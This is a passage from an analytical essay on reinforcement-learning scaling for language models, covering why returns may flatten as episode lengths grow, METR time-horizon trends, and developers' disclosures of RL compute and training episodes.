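### Why the curve might flatten

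In his essay, Ord suggested that the poor returns fit the small amount of information that reinforcement learning provides per FLOP. A reader objected that a constant inefficiency would not make the line less steep. Suppose a model's score rises by b points for every tenfold increase in compute:

score = a + b log₁₀ C

If another method needs k times as much compute to reach every score, its line is

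score = a + b log₁₀(C / k) = (a − b log₁₀ k) + b log₁₀ C

The line moves down by b log₁₀ k, but its slope is still b, even if k is in the millions, as in the hypothetical run's comparison with next-token prediction. A constant shortage of information can therefore explain why improvement starts late, but not why the line stays flatter. Ord agreed that his explanation was not quite the right shape for the evidence.

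The line can flatten if episodes get longer during training. Total compute is proportional to the number of episodes, n, times their average length. If average length grows in proportion to n, compute grows as n², so 100 times the compute yields only 10 times as many episodes. A score that is linear in log n then has half the slope when plotted against log compute. More generally, if average length grows as nᵏ, the slope is divided by k + 1.

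In DeepSeek's report on R1, which Ord cited, the average response grew roughly linearly from 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 updates. Because the responses did not start at zero length, the effect is a little weaker than in the simple case. Training for 8,000 updates takes about 51 times as many tokens as training for 800, which would divide the slope by 1.7. In Cheng and colleagues' longer run, 75% more updates took nearly twice the compute, which is consistent with the same effect but could also be explained by changes in hardware efficiency.

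The reader suggested two other reasons for a flatter line. Rewards carry less information as the pass rate approaches 100%, and a model can overfit its training tasks until further training no longer improves its test results. More tasks, or harder ones, can reduce both problems. The reader expected companies to spend more on tasks as compute became expensive, which would bring the slope closer to that of pre-training.

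Ord estimates that reinforcement learning must be scaled up by three times as many orders of magnitude as pre-training for the same gain, so matching a hundredfold increase in pre-training would take 1,000,000 times more reinforcement learning. The reader guessed 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude, which would mean 1,000 to 10,000 times more. Episode length growing in proportion to the number of episodes would double the orders of magnitude needed, which could explain all of the reader's estimate but only part of Ord's.

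Holding episode length constant would avoid this source of flattening. Khatri and colleagues found almost the same B at both of their output limits, which fits this prediction. Episode length also need not rise steadily with ability. Meta penalises long reasoning during training, and on some tests its model Muse Spark first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its answers again.

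In the digit experiment by Hilton and colleagues, the number of attempts needed to reach 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with the horizon. Each horizon stayed fixed during training, so a longer one mostly shifted the curve. But they speculate that in other tasks, the effective horizon grows during training as the agent moves on to skills with slower feedback. A developer who keeps lengthening tasks could therefore see the curve both shift and flatten.

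### The growth in task length

So far, the tasks that finished models can do have quickly grown longer. The table lists METR's 50% horizons. A model's 50% horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | About 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
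| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Evaluated March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first two figures predate a correction that lowered METR's estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Even so, the horizon grew roughly twelvefold in a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon has recently grown by a factor of about 10 a year, up from about 3 before 2024. It predicts, for much the same reason as Ord, that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending.

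The measurements cannot yet show whether that slowdown has begun. METR warns that measurements of horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in June 2026 it described its results for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. It has not yet published horizons for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The human times are also uncertain. According to the blog post *review measuring ai ability to complete long software tasks*, METR's original study averaged only the times of people who succeeded. The study also gave people at most eight hours, so its timings cannot cover tasks as long as Mythos Preview's horizon.

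Greater reliability on each step can lengthen the horizon without longer training episodes. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) calculates the effect for a task made of independent steps. If the model fails each step with probability ε, its horizon at success rate q is

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ln q / ε

Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. If each step is one minute of human work, a 50% horizon of one hour implies an error rate of about 1.2% per minute, and a horizon of 12 hours implies about 0.1%.

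METR's trend is therefore weak evidence that training on long episodes is affordable, because companies may have used few of them. It is stronger evidence against the prediction that models will fail at long tasks because training on long episodes is too expensive. Longer horizons also make long tasks more useful for training. At the 50% horizon, where a model passes half the time, a pass-or-fail result provides one bit of information. In the simple model above, a task four times as long has a pass rate of 6% and provides 0.34 bits.

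Horizons are much shorter when a model has to be more reliable. In the simple model, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's original study found that it was roughly a fifth. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so a model keeps failing some short ones.

AI companies' own research also seems harder than METR's tasks. According to a September 2026 Help Net Security article, OpenAI measured its research agents and found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. The agents completed fewer than half of such tasks without help, so if the hours refer to human working time, their unaided 50% horizon on this work is below eight hours. That could support Ord's expectation that gains will be narrow, but research tasks also tend to have vaguer goals and less reliable checks on the result.

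### What developers have disclosed

Tests of finished models are indirect evidence because companies seldom publish how they trained the models. To test the cost argument, an outsider would need to know how much compute went into reinforcement learning, how long the episodes were and what kind of reward the model received. The table lists some of the main disclosures.

| Model | Date | Reinforcement learning compute | Training episodes |
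| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o1 | September 2024 | Relative amounts only | Not published |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of pre-training | 5.3 million, with average length growing to about 9,000 tokens |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | More than 10 times o1's | Not published |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | About as much as pre-training, according to xAI's chart | Not published |
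| Meta Muse Spark | April 2026 | Progress by number of updates, without absolute compute | A penalty for long reasoning, but no lengths |
| Reflection Beam | 2026 | Up to 10,496 GPUs at once | More than 80 million, half finished within about 12 minutes |

DeepSeek's figures provide a check on the FLOP formula. Its model has 37 billion active parameters, so 5.3 million attempts averaging about 5,000 tokens would take roughly 8 × 10²¹ FLOP. Over 100,000 GPU-hours, that is about 2 × 10¹³ FLOP per second for each GPU, or around 2% of the chip's top speed. The calculation is rough, but slow generation and idle chips probably account for much of the shortfall.

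Grok 4 is the best evidence that a company has been willing to spend heavily on reinforcement learning. If its pre-training took as much compute as Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, its reinforcement learning took about 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is enough compute for about 570 million of the hypothetical run's million-token episodes, or 5.7 million episodes of 100 million tokens. xAI's chart does not show whether Grok 4 trained on long tasks or on a very large number of short ones.

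The missing information about rewards matters just as much. Rapid progress on long tasks would count against the strong form of the cost argument if companies had trained mainly on long episodes with a single reward at the end. If they used partial credit, token-level scores or mostly short tasks, the same progress would show that they had found ways around the shortage of information per episode. Cursor's training of Composer 2.5, for example, combined attempts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens with token-level feedback.

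A direct test would require training the same model on tasks of several lengths, with the same kind of reward and similar starting pass rates, and publishing the compute needed for equal improvement. Khatri and colleagues' comparison of output limits is the nearest published example, but it covers only maths problems that a model answers in a single turn. They left multi-turn tasks, including agent work, for future research.
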